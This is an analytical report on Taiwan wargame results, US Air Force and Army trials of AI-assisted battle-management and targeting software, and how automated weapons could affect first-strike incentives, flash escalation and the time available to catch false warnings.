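Cancian and colleagues did three runs of a base scenario, which used the assumptions they considered most likely. In the other runs, they changed some assumptions, usually in China's favour. The figures below are averages, except for the last row, which comes from a single run.

| Scenario | Length of play | US combat aircraft lost | Chinese ships lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
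| Base | 14 days | 270 | 138 | China defeated twice, and losing in the third run |
| Pessimistic | 21 days | 484 | 113 | Mostly stalemate, with no clear Chinese win |
| Optimistic | 7 days | 200 | 129 | China defeated |
| Taiwan fights alone | 70 days | none | 34 | China takes Taiwan |

Umpires stopped most runs once the result looked clear, so these lengths don't show how long a war would last. The designers expected that a campaign fought to its conclusion would generally take months.

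The United States lost two aircraft carriers and seven to 20 other large warships in every run of the base scenario. It lost about 3,200 troops on average, and China lost 10,000, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost*.

Whether China failed depended on four conditions: Taiwan had to resist, the United States had to join within days and at full strength, its aircraft had to be able to use bases in Japan, and it needed enough long-range anti-ship missiles. To produce a Chinese victory over the United States, the designers had to write a special scenario in which Japan stayed neutral and American bombers were ineffective.

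Better pilots and fighters made little difference, because about 90% of the aircraft that the United States and its partners lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them. Software that won every dogfight, as the winner of DARPA's 2020 contest did in simulation, would have changed little under these rules. Spreading aircraft over more airfields and building concrete shelters saved many more aircraft.

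Speed did matter in the campaign's central race, in which China had to capture a working port or airfield before it lost its landing ships. China could land about 16,000 troops in the first three and a half days, and sinking the ships a day sooner would have kept some of those troops off the island. But in every base run, the United States used up its best anti-ship missiles, about 450 in all, within a week. A force that found and struck ships twice as fast would have run out in half that time. The designers got a larger effect by assuming that a second, much more plentiful missile couldn't hit moving ships. China's fleet then survived longer and landed more troops.

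### Did anyone vary the speed of decisions?

Cancian and colleagues identified 25 uncertain assumptions, but none concerned how fast commanders decide or how much AI they use. They allowed only weapons and methods that a country had demonstrated or had firm plans to field, so players who proposed new systems usually couldn't use them. They also left out cyberattacks on military command systems, so the game had little of the chaos that officials expect when headquarters lose touch with their forces.

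The wargames did vary delays measured in days. In some runs Taiwan's forces were paralysed for the first four days, and in others the United States didn't start fighting until two weeks after the invasion. Both delays helped China a great deal, which supports the view that a slow response can lose a campaign. But shock and political hesitation caused these delays. Better software would not make a president decide to go to war, though it might help a Taiwanese headquarters move its brigades sooner.

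The nearest thing to a test of reaction speed was a change to the ships' missile defences. About 7% of supersonic missiles hit their targets in the base scenario, and 25% did in the pessimistic version of ship defence. Cancian and colleagues cite a historical count of 162 cruise missiles fired at warships since 1967, of which 60 hit. Ships that were on high alert and defended themselves faced 124 of those missiles, and 34 hit, or 27%, which is close to the pessimistic figure. Of the 38 missiles fired at other ships, 26 hit, or 68%. Some of those ships had defences and never used them, so getting a crew or a machine to respond in time clearly matters a lot.

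Weaker defences on both sides hurt China more, because it had far more ships within range of enemy missiles. By the same reasoning, if AI improved both navies' missile defences equally, China's invasion fleet would benefit more than the American navy. Each navy would still want better defences, but the side with more to protect may gain most from faster ones, whichever side automates first.

An Atlantic Council exercise came closer to varying the time leaders had. *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Gilbert and Imai, 2025) describes two exercises called Guardian Tiger, set in 2030, with more than 60 officials, military officers and outside experts. In the first, North Korea attacked South Korea and China sent forces into the North. When North Korea set off a small nuclear weapon at sea, the US team could not agree on a response.

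The organisers then replayed part of the war, giving the US team a new regional headquarters and more time to consider its options. This time the team prepared a large conventional strike in advance, which let it strike back quickly after a North Korean nuclear attack on a naval base. It then opened negotiations. But the players had already been through the crisis once, so nobody can tell whether the new headquarters, the extra time or their experience made the difference.

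A game like the CSIS one could fairly easily include a cleaner test, in which one side gives new orders every day and the other every three and a half days, with everything else unchanged. Umpires could also delay or lose some orders at random to represent jamming. If the side with more frequent orders won no more often, that would count against the idea that the faster side wins a campaign.

### What drove escalation

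CNAS's *Dangerous Straits* (2022) describes a game run with NBC's *Meet the Press*, in which US and Chinese teams fought over Taiwan in 2027. Neither side won quickly, and the designers concluded that neither was likely to have the upper hand after the first week. At the end, no one felt they had won or lost, according to CNAS's *Wargame offers lessons for Defense Department* (2022). China had little hope of a fait accompli, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win* reports. The war still escalated quickly, with both teams crossing lines the other had warned about. The designers thought each side could easily misread the other's signals.

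For *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham added nuclear weapons to the CSIS game and ran it 15 times. The pressure to use them came mainly from losing, and was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule.

In the Heritage game the positions were reversed. Its 15 players, from political, policy and defence backgrounds, played four turns as advisers to the two governments. The Chinese team was winning, believed time was on its side and never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first. The American team used them against Chinese air bases in the last turn because it had almost run out of precision weapons and jet fuel. Members of the Chinese team said they would have kept fighting and would have considered nuclear strikes on air bases in the continental United States.

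Keay and Peters conclude that a force becomes willing to use nuclear weapons once its conventional strength has fallen far enough. That is plausible, but they built part of this result into the scenario by starting the United States with less than 40% of what it needed in some categories of munitions and fuel.

Some American players afterwards wished they had used nuclear weapons at the start, while the Chinese troops were still crowded on the beaches. One wrote that the United States "needed to be more aggressive more quickly". The Chinese team said it had feared this most. But it had also agreed at every stage to answer any American nuclear strike with one of its own, so an earlier decision might only have started the nuclear exchange sooner.

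The CNAS exercises suggest that nuclear weapons become more tempting as conventional munitions run out. The exercises cannot show how likely a first nuclear strike is 40 days into a war, because the organisers scripted one at the end of the first move. In an earlier pair of CNAS exercises, neither Chinese team felt a need to use nuclear weapons early, though one struck Guam with a small nuclear weapon after American attacks on mainland China (CNAS (2023)).

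The second Guardian Tiger exercise began with a failing Chinese landing on Taiwan. China attacked bases in Japan to regain momentum. The US team tried to limit the war by sparing mainland China, but it also moved nuclear-capable fighters to Japan, and both the Chinese and North Korean players called the aircraft a critical concern. North Korea gradually joined in and, in the fourth turn, hit a South Korean air base with a small nuclear weapon. Play ended with the United States and South Korea preparing to overthrow the North Korean government while the fighting over Taiwan continued.

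Garlauskas and colleagues argue that a crisis could escalate too fast for leaders to direct everything from the top. However, they didn't measure how fast, and neither they nor Keay and Peters state how many days a turn represents, so three turns to a nuclear explosion might mean three days or three months. Garlauskas and colleagues recommend mostly organisational changes. They want allied headquarters to agree on procedures and prepare options before a war.

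Defeat, empty magazines and misread deployments usually build up over days or weeks, so leaders have at least some time to think. But these games couldn't have shown a war growing out of a mistaken launch and a ten-minute decision, because no player had to decide how to respond to a single radar contact. Designers who wanted to study hurried mistakes would need much shorter turns, at least for the moments when a missile might be in the air. CSIS's *Lights Out?*, which covers 26 runs of a later blockade game, also found that escalation was hard to contain.

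### What classified games can add

Officials sometimes cite classified games that the public cannot examine. In July 2021 General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, said that an American concept for fighting a war had "failed miserably" in one such game in October 2020. The American side had counted on plentiful information but had to fight without it from the start. The Washington Times (2023) reported that analysts and organisers have said China often wins the US military's games.

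Hyten's account is good evidence that the concept had a serious weakness under at least one set of assumptions. It doesn't show how likely that weakness is to matter in a war. Outsiders can't tell whether the umpires had decided beforehand that the networks would fail, or how many times anyone tried the concept. The account also doesn't show that faster software would have helped a side that had lost its information.

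Cancian and colleagues offer several reasons why secret games might go worse for the United States than theirs did. Games with short turns may end before American reinforcements arrive. Umpires who use their own judgement may overrate China, much as many analysts overrated Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Organisers also often want to find weaknesses, so they choose the situations most likely to break a plan. The share of such games that the United States loses is therefore a poor estimate of its chances in a war.

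Secret data can be better than public data, especially on the range of a missile or the noise of a submarine, but it can also be badly wrong. Classified tests predicted that the AIM-9J air-to-air missile would hit 92% of the time, but in Vietnam it hit 13% of the time. A classified game may still include real weapons and network faults that the CSIS designers had to leave out. A reader who can't see the assumptions can't easily tell which set of games is closer to the truth, and should give a report that "China won", without those assumptions, little weight in either direction.

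### Few runs and no forecast

The best argument for wargames is that people react to each other and notice when a plan has stopped making sense. A model with a simple rule might keep sending aircraft at a fleet after the long-range missiles had run out, until no aircraft were left, whereas a human player would choose another target. New players also try things that the designers hadn't considered. In one CSIS run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. Other Chinese strategies did much better, so a team that had seen only that run would have drawn a misleading conclusion.

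Games can also reveal problems worth fixing, which an air force can act on without knowing how likely the war is or who would win. The CSIS runs repeatedly showed aircraft parked close together without shelters, and a missile stock that ran out after a week.

The results are much weaker as forecasts. CSIS ran 24 games, but its 25 uncertain assumptions would produce more than 33 million combinations even if each had only two possible values. China won none of the three base runs. Even if those runs were random samples from real wars, which they were not, China could have had a 63% chance of winning each one and still won none of the three about one time in 20.

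Designers can also draw opposite lessons from similar games. Keay and Peters think that the United States needs more kinds of nuclear weapon in the region. In the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, members of the CSIS team use their 15 runs to argue against a larger arsenal. Fifteen runs are better evidence than one, but both conclusions depend heavily on which side the designers expected to be losing and how many conventional missiles they gave that side.

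## Exercises that timed AI-assisted decisions

The Taiwan wargames gave both sides the same number of decisions, so they couldn't test whether deciding faster helps. The US Air Force has come closer to testing this with a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in April 2025. Over two weeks, programmers write software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers solve simulated problems, and researchers compare how people perform with and without the software.

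### The 2025 experiments

In DASH 1, battle managers had to work out what they could usefully and lawfully do about something that had appeared on the battlefield, such as attack it, rescue it or resupply it. Four companies and one Air Force team wrote software to help them. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the average decision took a seventh as long with the software as without it. The software also produced three times as many valid answers as people working alone, with a similar error rate. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosts the experiments, and most of the published figures come from her articles.

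The battle managers worked through one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. If half of them had used the software first, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. Seven teams took part, six from companies and one from the Air Force. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did, and was about as accurate as they were.

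Other accounts of the same experiment give different figures. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who took part, said the software needed about eight seconds and people 16 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, which would make the software about 120 times as fast. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, put the gain at 16 times. Claude also counted ten options from the software and three from people, which is far from 30 times as many. The two officers may have been timing different things, such as the software alone and the software with a person checking it.

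Claude warned that some of the options wouldn't have worked. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Large numbers of options can also create work. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution to one problem would need 50 minutes, three times as long as planning by hand. The software ranked its recommendations, so an officer could look at just the first few, but would then be relying on the ranking.

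In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber strike might combine a route with refuelling aircraft and attacks on enemy air defences. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. This is the most impressive result of the series because the software improved the quality of the plans as well as the speed.

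Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered them, but the software didn't. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual weapons data.

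The company behind the 97% tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could read them. During a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as new reports arrived. The experiment's organisers added weather by hand, through notes about closed airfields and delays. Producing a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

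The headline comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance. Henley doesn't report what share of the output from the other tools, or from the best human team, was workable. Comparing the average tool with the average team would be fairer, and might still favour the software.

Checking the plans reduces the software's speed advantage. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point. If an officer needs five minutes to check and finish each plan, whether a person or the software drafted it, the human plan takes 24 minutes and the software's plan takes six, making the software four times as fast rather than 19 times. That would still save a lot of time for a staff with many plans to write.

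### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in one experiment, called MASH. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software it could finish five or six in that time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). That is about ten minutes each. By then his team had also practised for a week, with programmers sitting behind them and fixing problems as they arose. Ohlund's staff were still analysing the data when he spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and he would say only that initial trends showed a significant acceleration.

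Ohlund also pointed out that a battle manager lacks the authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for the commander who has it. If faster staff work produces options more quickly than that commander can study them, they will form the queue that Hill and Gerras predicted, unless the commander delegates some decisions or the staff sends only its best options.

The latest DASH round added changes to the rules of engagement during play. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or quality figures for this round. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory and that future ones would too, using ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what a commander would face in a near-peer war, but they are much harder to grade than a choice of missile, which an examiner can mark right or wrong. To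 judge a decision to hold half the missiles back, an examiner may have to play out the rest of the battle.

### Scarlet Dragon and the Maven Smart System

The Army's best-known trials are about staff numbers as much as speed. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters that commands several divisions, has used its Scarlet Dragon exercises since 2020 to develop the Maven Smart System software, which US forces later used against Iran. Soldiers practise the whole kill chain and sometimes fire live weapons on a range.

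*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Without Maven, soldiers collect the images, request permission and match weapons to targets by hand.

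Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system, and attended one exercise in June 2023. CSET did not run its own timed comparison. The study doesn't report how many targets each cell handled per hour or how often each made mistakes. The two cells also worked in different conditions, since one was fighting a war and the other was training. Even so, the saving would be large if the real figure were 90% rather than 99%, since the corps would still need only 200 people.

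A smaller cell is also easier to hide and move, even if it decides no faster. Twenty people can work in a cellar, but an army would struggle to hide 2,000 people with their vehicles, generators and radios from Chinese drones and satellites, or to move them every few hours.

The often-quoted rate of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal. Probasco writes that army leaders hope to make that many good decisions to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. One commander approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, less than a fifth of the 20 seconds that the user of Israel's Lavender system described.

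C4ISRNET reported that a general from the corps said soldiers could now complete a digital "target pass" in under a minute. According to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), an official at the intelligence agency that runs the Maven programme said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. A rate of 5,000 a day is about 208 an hour. These figures don't show how many of the targets were real.

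In an early live exercise, soldiers searched 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia, and an aircraft dropped two bombs on range targets, according to Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*. Range targets are easy because they don't drive away or jam the aircraft.

The exercises did show how soldiers cope when the software gets worse. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. This is encouraging evidence that people don't always accept the machine's suggestions. But these soldiers had developers close at hand and could tell that something was wrong, and an enemy who planted false targets would try to keep them from noticing.

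### A battle against a human opponent

One older experiment did include an opponent and jamming. In 2020, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to represent a small ground battle between American and Russian companies (perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers each). *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a baseline game and one with robotic combat vehicles. People steered some of the robots by radio, while others were fully autonomous.

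Compared with autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely steered vehicles had clear weaknesses that the opponent could easily exploit. Players often sent robots ahead as armed scouts, and in many cases explicitly as bait. A commander can locate an enemy gun by letting it destroy a robot, but would not want to sacrifice a crew that way.

The game supports the case for autonomy under jamming better than the case for fast decisions. The researchers wrote the rules for how the robots behaved and how well jamming worked, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. They also played only one game of each kind. The technology has changed a lot since then, but the method is still useful because the players faced an opponent who was trying to beat them.

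Reaction time matters most directly in air combat. In September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA flew an AI-controlled F-16 against a piloted one in close-range dogfights over California. They announced the flights the following April but did not say which aircraft had won.

### Speed, quality and winning

The table separates what the planning and ground trials measured. Only the last column is about success in a fight.

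| Trial | Speed or effort | Quality of decisions | Result against an opponent who jams, deceives and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | One seventh of the time | Errors about as common as people's | None published |
| DASH 2 | 8 seconds against 16 minutes (Claude), or 16 times as fast (Ohlund) | About the same as people's, with some unworkable options | None published |
| DASH 3 | Under 1 minute against 19 | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% | None published |
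| MASH | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | Better in the second week, no figure | None published |
| Scarlet Dragon | About 20 staff instead of more than 2,000 | No error rate published | None published |
| RAND, 2020 | Not timed | Players discussed the robots' limits | One game with robots, in which remotely steered vehicles did badly |

High scores for speed and quality may not carry over to a battle. Suppose officers planning by hand produce three missile strike plans an hour and half are workable, for an average of 1.5 good strikes. Software produces 30 plans, of which 97% are workable, so the force launches 29 strikes. Now suppose nine in ten of the software's targets are decoys that it mistakes for missile launchers. About three of the 29 strikes then hit a real launcher. That is twice as many as the officers managed, even if they never mistook a decoy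 for a launcher, but the force has wasted 26 missiles in an hour. In the CSIS wargame the United States ran out of its best anti-ship missiles within a week, so a force might not be able to keep this up for long.

Decoys are a realistic worry. Steckler recalls that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable and plywood weapons as decoys. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

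The Air Force could test whether the software helps a staff win by giving two staffs the same forces, letting only one use the software, and having each fight the same human opponent, who could jam radios and plant false reports. Repeating the battle with the software given to the other staff would reduce the effect of any difference in skill between them. If the staff with the software won more often, that would be much better evidence for faster decisions than a count of plans produced per hour.

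### Getting the software into use

Programmers wrote the first DASH tools in about a week, but officers can't use a new tool at a headquarters, even one that saves 18 minutes on every plan, until it is certified for classified networks. Breaking Defense reports that certification can take months. In the latest DASH round, more than a year after the first, Air Force officers still described the move to those networks as the next step.

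Other AI tools have spread quickly. The number of AI users at the Pentagon rose from about 80,000 to 1.5 million, or about half of its staff, in the year to May 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). But many of them may be using a chatbot to summarise documents, which requires much less testing and training than planning an air strike.

Hegseth's January strategy set July 2026 as the deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. They argue that the department can now buy AI faster than it can evaluate it. On 1 May it raised the number of companies with advanced AI models cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but it did not add evaluation staff or facilities to match. According to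 a government audit, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. His main example is autonomous drones, and several of his cases involve delays far longer than any commander takes to make a decision.

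- Supply. The Replicator programme, which began in 2023, promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years and had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, or 375 an hour, so at that rate Replicator's deliveries would have lasted less than three hours.
- Culture and training. The Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014 and continued until 2025, although units had started leaving the drones behind when they deployed. Steckler served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the programme.
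- Testing. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. It decided to retire the aircraft in 2024.
- Data. An Army project manager said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, which makes it hard to use for training AI.

These examples suggest that, for drones and planning software, slow production, certification and training currently hold the US military back more than slow decisions do. The comparison is rough, because nobody has measured both kinds of delay in the same units or estimated how each would affect a battle. It also doesn't apply to a ship with half a minute to stop a missile, because navies adopted automatic defences long ago. None of the DASH or Scarlet Dragon tasks had to be finished within seconds to save the people doing them.

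In Ukraine, software has helped a great deal without speeding up anyone's decisions. Steckler cites a 2025 CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though their precision remains low. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300. If a $600 drone succeeds 15% of the time, each arrival costs $4,000. With the module, the drone costs $900 and succeeds 75% of the time, so each arrival costs $1,200. For the same money, an army would get more than three times as many drones to their targets, if it could buy enough modules and train people to use them.

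Skipping tests to save time is risky. Replicator bought the Switchblade, a small attack drone that costs about $100,000, fairly quickly by Pentagon standards. Steckler writes that limited early testing had left the Switchblade unprepared for jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. He would keep the tests but modernise them with better facilities and clear minimum standards. He would also test cheap drones in the field and update them often.

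Some programmes have been quick. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS. US forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The company copied Iran's Shahed drone, so it started from a design that already worked.

Steckler expects a major war with China to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not the shortage of factories or the dependence on Chinese motors, batteries and rare earths. Even in Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted small piloted drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed too crude. Front-line needs eventually changed their minds, but by then Russia had gained an early advantage.

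## How automation could raise or lower the risk of escalation

Software that helps a force win battles could still make war more likely, or help a small clash grow. No two countries have yet gone through a crisis with large numbers of autonomous weapons on both sides, so most arguments about this rest on reasoning about causes. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office from 2022 to 2024, examined two possible causes in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". As GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises them, autonomous weapons may act faster and may give people less control over what happens in battle. Greater speed doesn't always mean less control, since software that passes a warning to a president sooner may give the president more control.

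### Fear of being struck first

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who developed much of the theory of deterrence, illustrated the basic danger in 1960 with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both may prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

Schelling wrote of a "premium on haste", the advantage of attacking first. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) apply this idea to automation in *A Stable Nuclear Future*. They suggest that one side's faster reactions might strengthen deterrence and give its leaders more time, but that it could be harmful if both sides react at machine speed.

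A simple rule shows why. A government that cares only about its own losses should strike first if

p(L2 − L1) > (1 − p)C

Here p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, L2 is the loss if the enemy strikes first, L1 is the loss if the government strikes first, and C is the loss from starting a needless war. The left side is the expected reduction in loss from striking first, and the right side is the expected loss from starting a needless war. The two are equal when p = C ÷ (C + L2 − L1), so the government should strike first if it thinks p is higher than that. The losses below are on an arbitrary scale.

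| Situation | L2 | L1 | C | Strike first if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| A faster first strike | 100 | 20 | 60 | 43% |
| A better defence | 80 | 60 | 60 | 75% |
| A defence that also weakens retaliation | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| An enemy that can certainly retaliate | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95% |

Under the starting assumptions, a government that puts the chance of an enemy attack at 50% would wait. If it then acquired drones that could destroy most of the enemy's aircraft on the ground, it would attack. An enemy that knows about the drones can make the same calculation. Its own p would then rise, and may pass the threshold at which it would attack first.

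*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that swarms of small drones would make surprise attacks more tempting because the drones are cheap, put no pilots at risk and can attack from many directions at once. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 very small drones. Fighter jets had already released drones of this type in flight.

However, fear of attack has seldom been enough to start a war. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found that three of the 67 wars between states since 1816 began mainly because one side expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Leaders also have choices that the rule leaves out, such as moving aircraft to other bases or phoning the enemy. Both take time, so faster weapons would do the most harm if they left leaders only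 the rule's two choices.

### Flash wars

Automated systems could also escalate by reacting to each other. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a crisis. Each swarm's software has to respond to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and fires. The other swarm detects real shots and fires back. By the time an officer looks at a screen, each country has evidence that the other attacked.

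Something similar happened on Amazon, where two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million in April 2011. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so a price of $100 would reach $23.7 million after 52 rounds. No one bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed the price.

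The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose each side's software launches six drones for every five that it detects coming, and takes five seconds to respond. If one side launches ten drones by mistake, the thirteenth response will come a little over a minute later and contain more than 100. But if one side's software launches four drones for every five, the exchange shrinks by 4% with each pair of responses (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) and dies out. In this simple case, caution on one side is enough to stop the escalation. In practice, Altmann and Sauer point out, nobody can test how two opposing swarms would interact before they meet.

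Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this kind of runaway exchange a "flash war". He named it after the stock market's flash crash of May 2010, which White also used as a warning.

The official American account of the crash describes a similar loop. An investment fund used a program to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. Some traders and researchers dispute how much the fund's program contributed to the crash.

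Regulators later introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too quickly. Scharre warns in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such protection. Missile strikes also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades after the crash.

But a flash engagement is much more plausible than a flash war. A share price can fall without anything physical moving, whereas a swarm runs out of drones and the next ships or aircraft may take hours to arrive. Governments would have time to think before the next round, as India and Pakistan did for most of their four days of fighting. A flash engagement could still become a war if governments had connected larger weapons to the same automatic responses, or if leaders panicked. James Johnson is especially worried about cyberspace, missile defence and attacks on satellites.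 Of these, cyberspace is the most like a stock market, because computer code doesn't have to fly to its target.

Like White, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military circuit breaker. Its version would automatically restrict what AI systems can do once fighting passes a set intensity. A force could adopt this on its own, but stopping fire while the enemy kept shooting would be dangerous. The danger would be smaller if the restriction applied only to attacks. A swarm could still shoot down anything that approached it, but an officer would have to approve an attack on a ship or base.

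### Less time to catch a mistake

Faster weapons and faster staff work can also leave people too little time to notice an error. Suppose checks take five minutes on average to catch a false warning, and the chance of catching an uncaught false warning is the same in every minute. The share still uncaught after t minutes is then e^(−t/5). This means 14% of false warnings are still uncaught when leaders must decide if they have ten minutes, and 82% if they have one. To be as safe with one minute as with ten, the warning system would have to produce about a sixth as many false warnings.

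Automation can undo some of this damage. If software cuts the average check to 30 seconds, 14% of errors remain uncaught after one minute, the same share as after ten minutes with the slow check. But this works only if commanders use the time they save for checking.

The model probably overestimates the chance of correcting a mistake in a very short window. For example, a second radar that can't see a supposed missile for its first four minutes of flight can't expose a false warning within one minute. The model also overestimates the chance of correction in long windows, because more time doesn't correct some mistakes, such as the Pakistani public's misunderstanding of India's reply in May 2025.

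Altmann and Sauer point out that during the Cold War, people had time to double-check false warnings of nuclear attack. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that hurried people rely more on intuition than on slow reasoning. They may therefore be less likely to question a machine when there is less time to correct it.

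### Lost signals

Governments in a crisis use their forces to send signals. In 1961 the United States sent an extra army brigade to West Berlin. The brigade couldn't have stopped a Soviet invasion, but an invasion would have killed Americans, which would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who called such troops a "plate-glass window" that an attacker has to break. A few hundred drones in Berlin would have been a weaker signal, because the Soviet Union could have destroyed them without killing any Americans.

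A country can send a different signal with automated weapons, because nobody has to find the courage to give the order to fire. Sacks imagines a naval blockade by uncrewed vessels that automatically attack any foreign ship that comes within a set distance. He thinks the blockade is most stable if the weapons work reliably and the other side knows this. A captain who doesn't believe the vessels will fire by themselves may keep going and start the war the blockade was meant to prevent.

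The captain is hard to convince, because he can't see the software. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but can't show it to the other driver. The software may also miss the captain's signals. A human might hold fire on seeing his ship slow down and begin to turn away, but software that measures only distance would shoot. If the software fired because of a malfunction, the blockading government would struggle to prove it was an accident, since from the outside it would look the same as an attack that had been ordered.

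### Threatened nuclear forces

Automation could also increase nuclear risk if it helps one side find the other's missiles. Suppose AI analysis of satellite and drone data helps a country get good at tracking an opponent's truck-mounted missiles. The opponent fears losing them, so it keeps more ready to fire, lets junior commanders launch them or automates part of the launch process. Any of these steps would make it easier for a false warning or a broken radio link to start a nuclear war.

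*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), based on three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists at RAND, concludes that tracking is destabilising even if it doesn't work, as long as the opponent thinks it does. It also concludes that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than a finished one. One possible reason is that the opponent would feel pressure to act while it still could.

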